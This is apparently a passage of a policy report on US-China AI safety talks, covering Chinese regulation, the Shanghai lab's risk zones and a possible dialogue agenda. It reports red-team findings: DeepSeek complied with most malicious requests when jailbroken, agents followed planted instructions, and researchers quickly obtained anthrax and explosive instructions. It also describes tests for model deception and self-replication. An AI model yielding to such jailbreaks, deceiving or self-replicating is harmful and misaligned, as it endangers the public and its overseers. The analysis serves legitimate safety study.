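The overlap is strongest on ordinary product safety, since almost any government wants AI systems to be reliable. On dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or hacking, Siddiqui and colleagues found only moderate overlap. There was some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but much more discussion of both in the United States. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one version of a safety standard in 2024 and removed the reference in a later draft. A Chinese state think tank did test models for knowledge of hazardous chemicals, but it classified such knowledge as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American officials were instead asking how much a model would add to what a would-be attacker could already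 find on the internet.

Controls on data and computing power, the remedy closest to a limit on capability, are in the weak row. This may be poor evidence of China's attitude to limits, because the best-known American controls of this kind keep advanced chips from Chinese companies.

The comparison was meant to list subjects for talks, and it is more useful for that than as evidence of motive. Only 82 of the 241 Chinese passages came from Party or state bodies. Companies supplied 115, and a company may copy an American safety policy without any instruction from Beijing. The researchers also relied on judgment to decide how similar two passages were, and they did not formally measure how consistently they coded them.

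The American documents show that a text may be a poor guide to later conduct. Executive bodies supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from Biden's executive order on AI safety. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a Chinese researcher who had treated it as proof of lasting American intentions would have been wrong. Chinese texts can also change, as TC260's draft did, and local officials can ignore them.

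### How registration and testing work

China's binding rules are much better evidence, and the most important is the 2023 regulation on generative AI. Sheehan (2026) explains in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that a company must register a model with the government and test it before offering it to the public. The company screens its training data for forbidden material, then asks the model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects ranging from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. At least 90 percent of the answers must count as correct. The Cyberspace Administration must accept the filing before the company can legally launch the model.

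In March 2025 the administration released standards that spell out much of this work, and they took effect that November. According to the China Media Project, developers have to guard against 31 risks and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, that covers every language and type of content the model offers. Foreign regulators would recognize some of the risks, but violations of "core socialist values" come first, including threats to national unity and social stability. One set of sample questions, partly the work of a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

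The China Media Project argues that Westerners are wrong to take the shared phrase "AI safety" as a sign of agreement, because in China it primarily means political control. The objection is right about the main purpose of these tests but less persuasive as a criticism of all Chinese safety measures, because regulators have since used the same tools for other purposes. Besides the rules for companion chatbots, Sheehan mentions a labelling system for AI-generated content and safeguards for AI agents, which were still emerging in July 2026. Beijing was also speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law in May.

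The registration system still does little to limit capability. Siddiqui and colleagues explain that companies have to register a service if it could sway public opinion or mobilise people, however powerful the model is. Biden's order, by contrast, required developers to report models trained with more than 100 trillion trillion calculations, a rough measure of capability. Some Chinese scholars and industry experts have proposed similar thresholds, but the current system has none. The 2023 regulation also covers only models offered to the public, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without having to pass the tests.

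Even the pass mark, which tolerates one failure in ten, suits political control better than protection against catastrophe. An occasional wrong answer about Taiwan is an embarrassment that the company can correct, but if a model reveals secrets of making a pathogen at that rate, an attacker can keep asking until he has what he needs.

### Rules that did not slow the industry

Sheehan reports that the regulation at first made some companies wait several months for approval and led others to give up on generative AI and turn to industrial applications. When the rules took effect in mid-2023, the best Chinese models were far behind the American ones, and the gap looked likely to grow. A government that cared only about catching up would not have delayed its own companies then.

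The delays therefore count against the strongest version of the instrumental account, in which closing the capability gap comes before everything else. They give much weaker support to the constraining account, because the regulation's main purpose was to stop chatbots from breaking the censorship rules. That Beijing accepted delays to control information does not show that it would accept similar delays to keep a model from learning how to break into a power grid.

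Sheehan mainly argues that China largely caught up with the United States despite four years of heavy regulation. He credits its researchers, its big technology companies, and narrow, flexible rules that regulators revised as they learned. The rules can count as a costly signal even if, as a sceptic could object, such fast progress shows that they constrained little. The test is what a government expected to lose when it acted, and Beijing did not know in 2023 that its companies would do so well. According to Sheehan, regulators have since become faster and more reasonable. Beijing therefore gives up less by keeping the system now, which makes keeping it weaker evidence of its motives.

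*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes Chinese AI policy as a cycle between control and growth that depends on how strong Beijing thinks its technology and economy are. If this is right, Beijing should be more willing to impose rules when it feels strong. That would help explain why it was indifferent in Geneva and more interested in 2026, even if its leaders' view of AI's dangers had not changed.

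The evidence that Beijing regulates the uses of AI is very strong, because the rules are binding, they have delayed products, and officials have extended them well beyond censorship.

### An association with few powers

China took a step towards an AI safety institute in February 2025, when it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit. Writing in AI Frontiers that year, Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest found that the association had impressive people but almost no resources of its own. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and the association's main public spokesperson; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

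The members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank. With a network, the government did not have to choose one of several rival institutions to lead. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission has confirmed that the government backs the association. But it had no dedicated staff in 2025 and was not set up to do much research, testing or policy work itself. AI Frontiers points out that it is not the supervision system the Central Committee had promised.

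The association's founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could threaten humanity with catastrophe or extinction. Any limit on capability needs a threshold. But a threshold's effect depends on what developers must do after crossing it, and the association cannot compel them to do anything.

Voluntary promises by companies have similar weaknesses. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance that belongs to CAICT. The commitments closely resembled those that AI companies worldwide had made in Seoul that May. The alliance presented a slightly expanded version in Shanghai the following July, but DeepSeek and some others were missing from the new list. Elmgren, Singer and Guest add that companies worldwide have a patchy record of keeping the Seoul promises, and that none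 of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled theirs.

One reply to these doubts is that safety institutes elsewhere also began small, and that Washington has made cooperation harder. In March 2025 it put the Beijing Academy, a member of the association, on a blacklist that bars Americans from supplying it with technology. That may explain why the association has achieved little with American partners, but not why Beijing gave it no authority over Chinese companies.

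### The Shanghai tests

The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has gone further than the association it belongs to. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. Before then, Chinese researchers had done little work on models that deceive their operators or help people make weapons. The lab used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the risks and methods closely matched those in British and American work.

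The report on the tests covers seven dangers: hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. It places each model in one of three zones for each danger. A developer can release a green-zone model with routine monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

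No model reached the red zone, and all were in the green zone for hacking and uncontrolled research. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation because they were good at changing people's minds. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were in the yellow zone for deception or self-replication. The researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical weapons.

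The red zone is the closest thing to a rule for limiting capability from any Chinese institution in this account. The researchers described in advance when a developer should stop, and they tested Chinese models against those criteria. But the framework is a laboratory's proposal, and no law obliges a company to follow it. No model crossed a red line in the tests, so nobody had to decide whether to suspend work on a valuable product. The models of 2025 were also much weaker than those of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how Chinese companies would score now or how they would respond.

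This work is good evidence that China has serious, state-supported research on frontier AI safety. It is only modest evidence of the leadership's intentions, because leaders can fund a laboratory without planning to act on its findings.

### How easily Chinese models give dangerous answers

Tests from 2025 suggest that Chinese models refused dangerous requests less reliably than they avoided political ones, whereas one might expect equal reliability if Beijing cared as much about misuse as about politics. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, which is wording meant to get round a model's safeguards. The American models it tested complied with 8 percent. AI agents running on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, twelve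 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them.

The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, so it had an interest in the result. But the China Media Project found similar weaknesses in informal tests a couple of months later. Its researchers needed about five minutes to jailbreak DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max and get accurate instructions for making anthrax, explosives and fentanyl. Britain's institute had reported that some of the models it tested took up to seven hours to jailbreak. OpenAI had closed the same loophole long before, and it terminated the researchers' accounts after they tried one of the prompts. DeepSeek itself reported in its technical papers that its model's jailbreak rate was up to three times as high as those of comparable models from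 Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Earlier in 2025 the China Media Project had asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models gave only a standard statement about the government's good work, while Alibaba's recommended some unofficial programmes along with official ones. The two exercises can't be compared exactly, because they used different methods and only a few prompts, but they suggest that developers had put more effort into the answers that could lose them their licence.

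The weak safeguards on Chinese models are partly a technical problem. Chinese companies publish many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and run privately. Safeguards on a company's website do not apply to downloaded copies, and users can train away those built into the model. British testers have warned that open-weight models are especially hard to protect against misuse. Weak safeguards may therefore result more from the decision to publish the weights than from indifference to how people use the models.

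That decision weighs against the constraining account, because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. The China Media Project argues that a retreat would be nearly impossible, since open-source AI is national strategy and Xi promised in November 2025 to deepen it. Schaefer also sees open models as a geopolitical position, and says about 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones. She thinks a major security incident could still change Beijing's mind, but she expects, based on its handling of Covid-19, that it would close access without telling others what had happened.

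Domestic targets have a similar effect. The State Council's 2025 plan calls for AI to reach 70 percent penetration of the economy and society within two years, and provincial officials have often put such targets ahead of safety rules. The China Media Project cites a company that had announced plans for 70,000 self-driving vehicles. Only months after the company entered the business, one of its test vehicles ran over two pedestrians in Hunan. China already had standards for self-driving cars, so the case again shows how far conduct can differ from written rules.

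The jailbreak tests are more than a year old, and Chinese companies have released several generations of models since. But the tests remain good evidence that, under the rules of 2025, a model could pass China's political tests and still be dangerous.

### The response to calls for a slowdown

In the summer of 2026, American AI executives and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require slower development. This gave Beijing a chance to show its view on limiting AI capability. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) reports that some mainstream Chinese media covered these statements, but that Beijing did not officially respond.

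Beijing reacted only after 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing the development of new models, but also for tighter chip controls on China and a crackdown on distillation, so that American companies would keep enough of a lead to slow down. Two days later Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. He wanted AI development to be "open and inclusive", according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*.

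State media were harsher. Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook, and China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit". *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who thought that both the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused were trying to contain China.

Many reports described this as a rejection of any slowdown. Zhuang argues that the official attacks were overwhelmingly about Amodei's remarks on China and barely addressed whether to slow AI development. The timing supports this reading, because Beijing had not commented on earlier appeals for a slowdown. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society summarized the Chinese objection for the Associated Press by asking what cooperation would look like if Washington wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's computing power.

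The response fits neither account well. A government that wanted one-sided restraint should have welcomed American companies' offer to slow down, and could have praised it while condemning the chip controls. A government that wanted limits for everyone could have done the same and proposed its own terms. Beijing did neither, perhaps because it judged that any praise would lend support to an essay that called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world. It may also have expected nothing to come of the idea, since Trump had rejected it too.

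Outside the government, Zhuang found scepticism about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown could work, much as in the United States. In conversation, some influential members of China's AI policy community said they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in a slower pace as one response. Their views may reach the leadership, but they risk nothing by saying this in private, and Zhuang says the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing".

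Schaefer thinks China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. The narrowing capability gap helps explain why. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Euronews, 2026) reports that, by Stanford University's measure, the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. A country that has nearly caught up would give up a lot by stopping, especially if it suspected its rival would use the pause to pull ahead again.

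In December several senior Chinese experts discussed slowing AI development at a forum in Hong Kong. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relies on the South China Morning Post, calls them leaders, but they were scientists and policy advisers. Gao Wen, who directs a laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and said companies should be legally required to report incidents.

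Gao did accept restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. This narrow limit on capability would bind Chinese companies as well as American ones. Together with the Shanghai laboratory's red zone and the private remarks that Zhuang reports, Gao's view shows that limiting capability has respectable supporters in China. But it is only an adviser's opinion, and Beijing has not turned it into a rule, so the evidence that the government would limit capability is weak.

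Xue Lan, who chaired the discussion, warned that any such rule would be difficult to apply in practice because even developers may be unable to predict which model will exceed a limit. Regulators would therefore have to test models during training, long before companies have to register them for public release.

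## What talks are possible when motives are uncertain

American negotiators have to decide what to discuss with Beijing before they know why it wants to talk. Edelman said on the Brookings Institution podcast that the Track 2 talks he has joined for seven years rest on mutual interest, because the two governments don't trust each other. Official talks can work the same way, provided Washington would lose little even if Beijing wanted only chips and know-how. The 2026 proposals by American and Chinese writers differ mainly in how much good faith they require.

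### Limits on what each country builds

An agreement limiting both countries' AI would require the most confidence about motives. McGuire writes that Beijing might welcome "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities" later, once it had fallen well behind, but MacCarthy and Schonander present such constraints as one of his goals for the dialogue. For now, McGuire wants talks limited to safety, along with tighter export controls, and does not want Trump to seek an agreement.

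McGuire argues that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Within nine months, they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Chinese leaders have no such experience, he writes, and leading Chinese military strategists believe that concessions in arms talks helped bring down the Soviet Union. He thinks Washington would risk disaster by waiting for a similar crisis over AI.

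Each side would be accepting limits in exchange for limits on the other, so the negotiators would need authority over companies and armed forces, and engineers to tell them what a limit meant in practice. If Beijing's interest were wholly instrumental, an agreement signed today could bind the United States while Chinese companies quietly carried on. If Beijing does want limits, McGuire's plan to widen the lead first would delay an agreement unnecessarily. That delay could be harmful. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, warned in September 2026 that frontier models might soon exceed people's ability to understand and control them, if they had not done so already. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* recommends that Washington reassure Beijing that it does not mean to destabilise Chinese rule, which is nearly the opposite of the pressure McGuire proposes.

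McGuire says nobody could verify an agreement made now, but he expects Beijing to comply with a later one for fear that the United States would use its superior models to catch any cheating. He does not explain how a better model would find a secret training run.

### Chips in return for safety

Most American authors who discuss trading chips for safety reject the idea. The Commerce Department would have to take part, because it issues the licences, and if Beijing's interest in safety were purely instrumental, it would take the chips and promise tests that nobody could confirm. Sheehan's objection applies even if nobody cheats. Making advanced AI safe is an unsolved problem that keeps changing, and he doubts that a government would make progress on it as a half-hearted favour to another country. If Chinese officials are interested only in such a trade, he would walk away.

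Chips are what Beijing most openly wants, so if Washington refuses to offer them, it may have nothing else to trade for a painful step, such as delaying a dangerous model. Washington could reduce its risk by renting out computing power, which it can cut off, instead of selling chips. But it would still need to know whether Beijing was keeping the agreement, and Chinese companies could use the rented computing power to catch up in the meantime.

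### Warnings and red lines

According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, wants a "crisis management mechanism". The two governments would agree on red lines, meaning acts that neither should commit or permit, for AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, military escalation, the theft of models and their use by non-state actors. In the Institute for America, China, and the Future of Global Affairs' *ACF Voices on the Trump-Xi Beijing Summit* (2026), Triolo argues that Mythos showed the need for joint guardrails on releasing models that could enable biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

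The crisis mechanism needs much less good faith than the red lines do. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings modelled on the two militaries' talks about encounters at sea. Technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists would define what counts as an incident, exchange information routinely, agree how to notify each other and review incidents afterwards. The incident channel agreed in September would cover only part of this.

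A Chinese government that only wanted to catch up would still have a use for warnings. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Beijing worries that American companies will develop powerful cyber tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecommunications and logistics exposed. The greater danger is that one side will call and the other won't answer. Kimmel recalls that during the dispute over a Chinese spy balloon in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call.

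Red lines are harder, because they require each government to give up an option or restrain its companies. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, according to AI Safety in China. He wants the two countries to agree which uses are unacceptable, and to bring Britain, France and Russia into the pledge made in Lima. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, told CTV News that "in an ideal world" the two countries would set red lines for the most advanced open models (*As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts*).

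Such a red line would mostly bind China, whose companies publish many of their best models. MacCarthy and Schonander think Beijing would see American pressure for it as an attempt to hold Chinese companies back. They prefer joint technical work on making open models harder to misuse. If Beijing treats the talks as a means to other ends, it would probably accept only red lines that require it to give up nothing. But if it is worried about the same dangers, refusing to discuss red lines leaves each government to guess which acts the other would treat as an emergency.

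### Sharing methods without a bargain

MacCarthy and Schonander want a dialogue without negotiation. Specialists from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they find and reduce a short list of risks: hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The talks would exclude export controls and Chinese access to American models.

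*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) gives more detail on what the specialists could discuss. One subject is an experiment in which people with different levels of training attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help, to measure how much difference the model makes. The two sides could compare laboratory safety rules and harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. They could also discuss filters and restrictions that operate outside a model, but not safeguards that depend on its inner workings.

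Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" would involve much the same talks, but he expects them to achieve less. Each government would reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other did, and the important decisions would be domestic. The talks would help each side make those decisions well and see that the other was not ignoring the danger. Sheehan argues that without any information, leaders in both capitals will assume that their rival has abandoned safety to win the race.

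He does not ask the Americans to believe what they hear. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans can ask how they test for it, and can soon tell from the answers whether anybody has worked on the problem. This builds confidence in the other side's understanding but not in its intentions, since an official who knows a lot about testing may still mainly want chips.

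The method works only if the people who do the testing attend the talks. Triolo says political authority helps only if both sides bring "real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise". Knight and Singer would invite researchers from the China AI Safety and Development Association, who are close to the government but work outside it. They also suggest that Britain's AI Security Institute could talk to each side when relations are bad. Singer wants American companies to advise their government on what would reveal secrets, and officials to remember that the companies have their own interests.

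If China's interest were wholly instrumental, its delegates would take what was useful and offer little in return, and how much the United States lost would depend on what its own delegates chose to say. If China's interest is partly sincere, refusing to talk means that Chinese developers take longer to work out safety tests while they publish models that anyone can use or misuse.

### What Chinese experts propose

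Chinese proposals guard against the possibility that Washington, rather than Beijing, is using safety for other ends. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, published in the months after the Geneva meeting, reported that many Chinese experts thought the American strategy was disingenuous or meant to keep China in second place.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants cooperation to follow three principles, according to *AI Safety in China*. Under reciprocity, both countries would share methods for reporting incidents, evaluating models, testing them with deliberate attacks, detecting deepfakes and tracing the origin of content. Bounded scope would limit the talks to serious dangers, including loss of control, attacks on infrastructure and AI in nuclear command. Openness would keep the two powers from shutting other countries out of AI governance, and give developing countries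 a say.

Reciprocity also protects Washington, which could stop sharing if it got nothing in return. But the two sides would probably give different things. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, judges that the United States clearly leads in technical safety but could learn from China's experience of regulation. All three Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of incident reporting, which American officials had only discussed. Trading testing methods for administrative experience could be fair, but it would help Chinese engineers more than American ones.

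Other Chinese experts mostly ask for things that Washington has not ruled out. Xiao Qian suggests that the two sides work through the same imaginary incident, together or separately. Tsinghua CISS would organise the dialogue around misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems and wider effects on society. A scholar quoted in China Daily lists model safety testing among the possible subjects and calls cooperation "responsible self-protection", which is close to Sheehan's reasoning. Beijing has not adopted any of these proposals as its agenda.

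### How a test can help to build what it tests for

A test of whether a model can do something dangerous can also be used to train the model to do it. RAND gives cyber evaluations as an example. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a model can break into computers, so it writes several hundred hacking tasks and a program that scores the attempts. A safety team might run the test once and report the result, but another team could train the model to hack by running the test thousands of times and rewarding each success.

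A test can also leak the testers' methods for drawing out the most a model can do. Testers need these methods because a weak attempt would make the model look safer than it is. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved models' answers on many tasks and which developers have since built into some reasoning models. Even if a test reveals no such methods, a developer can use a reliable score to see whether a dangerous ability is improving.

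Other safety research carries similar risks. Training on human ratings teaches a model to follow whatever values the raters prefer, including the Communist Party's. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which RAND notes are especially useful to developers short of chips.

Bucknall and colleagues ask whether any joint work could advance AI capabilities generally, help the rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor. They conclude that research on verification and the drafting of shared protocols are less risky than joint infrastructure and evaluations. But a project's details matter more than its category, as the examples below show. The rows on safeguards and laboratory studies follow Knight and Singer.

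| Area | Safer to share | Riskier to share |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Definitions of an incident; thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Detailed practices for national security systems |
| Verification | Ways to prove how much computing power a training run used | Chip designs; security arrangements inside data centres |
| Infrastructure | General software for running tests | A shared computing cluster |
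| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers; research on whether tests are reliable | Hacking tests; techniques for drawing out a model's full ability |
| Safeguards | Filters and usage limits outside the model | Methods that need access to its inner workings |
| Laboratory studies | Safety rules; harmless substitute tasks | The way experts get dangerous help from a model |

The safer column contains mostly things that both sides already know or could publish, so less of it would make a model safer immediately. Bessent's planned exchange of practices for testing advanced models could belong in either column, depending on how specific the officials are.

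### A method that is 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable

Sheehan thinks Americans would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made its models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. He does not define the percentages, but suppose a Chinese model has a 4 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a year, and "25 percent safer" means cutting this to 3 percent. If risk rises in proportion to capability, the extra 2 percent brings it to 3.06 percent. The added capability would have to raise the risk by a third to cancel the benefit.

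The United States would also seem to lose little of its competitive lead. McGuire says AI models double in capability every four months and puts the American lead at eight months. At that rate, a 2 percent gain in capability takes about three and a half days, so ten such techniques would shorten the lead by about five weeks. With the percentages reversed, a single technique that made a model 2 percent safer and 25 percent more capable would shorten the lead by about 39 days and raise the risk of an accident by more than a fifth.

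China's motive matters less if a method improves capability and safety together. A developer who wants only the extra capability may be unable to get it without the extra safety, and Americans would then benefit whatever the developer intended. But with a test of hacking ability, a developer can train a model on the tasks and ignore the warning that the results provide. Washington should therefore consider, for each method, whether a Chinese company could keep the capability and discard the safety.

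Nobody can measure either effect so precisely, and an average gain of 2 percent could hide a much larger gain in designing pathogens. People may also take more risks with safer models. RAND compares this to drivers going faster because they have better brakes. In Sheehan's example, the benefit would disappear if the improvement led people to use the model about 31 percent more in dangerous settings. American officials had a similar worry about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They shared the idea with the Soviet Union but not with Pakistan, because they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it could control them better.

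### What either side could check

Promises about published models are the easiest to check. If Beijing promised that Chinese open models would refuse to help with biological weapons, American testers could download the models and test them. China's preference for open models makes such promises easier to check for Chinese companies than for American ones, which keep their best models on their own servers. But testing a published model reveals nothing about a better one that a company uses only internally.

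Governments could also discuss limits on computing power, and declare where their large data centres are, how many chips they contain and how much computing a training run used. Bucknall and colleagues think methods for verifying such claims would be unlikely to improve anyone's models. But the methods are at an early stage and would have to withstand physical tampering. Inspectors could also learn about a site's security while counting its chips. One way to limit what they learn is to follow the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so that each side knew in advance how much the other would see.

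Even an accurate count of computing power would not show what a model can do, or whether a company made it more capable by some other means. Current methods do not come close to proving mathematically that a large language model will behave safely. Neither side could easily check that the other's officials had reported everything their tests found.

Promises about intentions are the least reliable kind when motives are uncertain. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to support cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to their companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, since neither side would let the other judge its intent. The Lima pledge on human control of nuclear weapons has a similar weakness. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) urges Trump to put the pledge in writing and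 verify it as rigorously as the superpowers once counted warheads. Writing it down would be simple, but even an inspector with access to the command systems might not be able to tell how far a president had relied on a machine's advice.

The talks could cover verification itself. MacCarthy's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites American and Soviet work on satellite monitoring, inspections and exchanges of missile data as the Cold War precedent. Developing verification tools jointly would help each side trust them, although either side could hide a flaw that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws. This research would also be useful under McGuire's plan, because a later agreement would need tools that don't yet exist.

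### False assurance and delay

Sceptics fear that talks could leave the United States worse off than having no talks. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor after the Beijing summit that China might not be a trustworthy partner and that a dialogue would probably involve intellectual property theft. James Lankford, a Republican senator, supported the talks, so opinion does not simply follow party lines. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* accepts dialogue, voluntary norms and crisis channels but opposes binding commitments. It warns that finance ministries might negotiate formal frameworks because these look good at a summit.

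Talks can give false assurance even if no agreement is signed. American officials might hear a competent account of Chinese testing, conclude that Beijing had the problem under control and pay less attention to what Chinese companies released. Sheehan's distinction between understanding and intention is a sensible defence against this, but officials would have to remember it after a friendly meeting.

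The argument about delay is that long negotiations preserve existing conditions, which may suit Beijing. Kimmel concedes this, and also that China enforced earlier promises on trade and cybersecurity slowly and inadequately, but replies that some shared dangers are still worth discussing. He asked seven former American officials who had dealt with China, and six people from the unofficial talks or AI safety, to rate twelve topics. The former officials put only two above 50 percent for feasibility, which were nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The second group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals, so this small poll is at best weak evidence that people who have negotiated with Beijing expect less from talks.

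Waiting also has risks. RAND says that sharing nuclear locks with the Soviet Union succeeded partly because specialists had already been in contact, and that the lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. Officials who first meet during an AI emergency would have to work out at the same time who was responsible, what the other side's terms meant and whether to believe each other.

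Talks cause delay only if Washington postpones other measures for their sake, which it does not have to do. False assurance is harder to guard against, because the officials best placed to notice that a dialogue is failing are often the ones who arranged it.
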